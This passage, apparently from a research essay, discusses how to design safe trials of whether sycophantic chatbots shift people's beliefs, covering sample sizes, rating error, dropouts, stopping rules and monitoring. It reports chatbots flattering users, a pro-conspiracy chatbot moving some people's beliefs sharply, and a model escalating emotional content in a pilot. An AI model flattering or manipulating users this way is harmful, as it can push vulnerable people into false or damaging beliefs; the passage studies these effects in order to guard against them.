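A trial that counts people whose beliefs change a lot needs fewer people than one that compares averages, provided the ratings are precise. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points between people, a large change is a rise of twice that, and a single rating has a random error of 10 points. With one rating before and one after, error alone would make about 2 people in 1,000 appear to rise by 40 points, which is more than the number who really did. A trial that counted such rises would need about 160,000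 people per group.

If everyone rated the belief four times before the trial and four times after, averaging would halve the error. The researchers could then count rises of 30 points or more, which error alone would produce in only about 1 person in 90,000. They would need about 9,000 people per group. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that nobody's belief changes for other reasons. Beliefs do change for other reasons, so the researchers would need more people than this.

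Some people's beliefs shift a lot when a chatbot tries to persuade them. In the experiment with the pro-conspiracy chatbot, 7% of people moved by at least 40 points after one conversation. These people account for at least 2.8 points of the average rise of about 13. Nobody has shown that ordinary agreement from a chatbot causes such large shifts, but a trial that reports only an average can't rule them out.

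Kirk and colleagues examined each person's trends over the four weeks as well as the averages. They classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these people became sadder over time about each week's conversations ending, even as they liked the chatbot less. About one more person fell into this class for every 23 given a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one. The classes depend only on whether each trend went up or down, so people with nearly flat trends could be placed in any class by chance. The same calculation would work well for beliefs if the classes were defined more strictly, for example by a rise of 30 points that is still present a week later.

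Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This makes it less likely that those traits identify a vulnerable group, but other traits might. Sleep loss and a history of mania, which appear in the case reports, are better candidate risk factors for a delusional spiral.

The people most at risk may also be missing from the results. Fan and Liu rightly excluded anyone with severe depression or suicidal thoughts. In the three-week sycophancy trial, 15.7% of the people with a chatbot didn't finish all 12 sessions. That rate didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, but a single person with a serious reaction could easily be among those who didn't finish.

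How researchers fill in missing ratings can affect a trial's result. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and in one analysis assumed that the 26 people who dropped out after starting to chat hadn't changed their minds. This is cautious when a chatbot is supposed to help, because it makes the benefit look smaller. In a trial designed to detect harm, the same assumption would hide the change in anyone who left because they had become absorbed in a belief.

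Even if a trial of 2,000 people has no dropouts and no serious reactions, the true rate of serious reactions could still be as high as about 1 in 670.

### Trials that are safe enough to run

The simplest precaution is to study a belief that can do little damage. The number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths is harmless, but few people would think about it for three weeks. A suspicion about how a company rounds meter readings is more realistic. It would help if researchers could find out the answer but participants couldn't, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately from confidence and tell everyone the truth at the end. They should avoid beliefs about a participant's health, family or safety, where even a small shift could lead to a bad decision.

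Debriefing people with the truth worked very well after the pro-conspiracy chatbot, but it followed a single conversation. It may not be enough to correct a belief that someone has repeated for a month and perhaps told friends about. Researchers could start with a one-week trial, debrief everyone, and try three weeks only if beliefs had returned to their starting level a month later.

A stopping rule sets in advance what will end a person's participation. For example, the agreeable chatbot could be switched off for anyone who starts two sessions in a row with a rating 30 points above their first, or who reports sleeping much less than usual. This cuts short the process under study, but researchers can still count how many people in each group reach the limit. Rating errors will cause some false alarms in every group, so a higher count in one group is still informative. A separate committee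 should also be able to stop the whole trial.

Researchers need to monitor the conversations as well as the ratings. Before their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations and changed its instructions for every group. Velez and colleagues used software that alerted them immediately to unsafe exchanges. In the four-week trial, a "Report Harm" button let participants end a conversation and notify the researchers, though they used it only for technical problems. Such a button is least useful for someone in a belief spiral, who may be enjoying the conversation. Precautions also change what a trial measures. If researchers remove emotional escalation from a chatbot, a good result shows only that the corrected version is safer.

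Researchers can avoid adding risk by randomly assigning people either to keep the chatbot they already use or to switch to a version designed to reinforce beliefs less. Nobody would be exposed to more sycophancy than before, so the trial could include people who already hold an unusual belief. If beliefs strengthened less in the group that switched, the difference would show how much the ordinary chatbot had been contributing.

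There is good evidence that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, a conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.5 points more than a control conversation did, and a single tailored message reduced it by 10.3 points. Chatbots can also do this while a theory is still forming. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, run in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event. One to two months later, some but not all analyses also showed less belief in other conspiracy theories.

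That success makes a protective trial harder to interpret, because a chatbot that argues against a belief will weaken it whether or not the ordinary chatbot had been reinforcing it. The protective version should therefore stop endorsing the belief without arguing against it. Ibrahim and colleagues came close to this with their neutral chatbot, by removing validating language from replies the model had already written. Their method would also have to edit replies that treat the belief as true without praising the user, such as an estimate of how much a whole street has lost to rounding.
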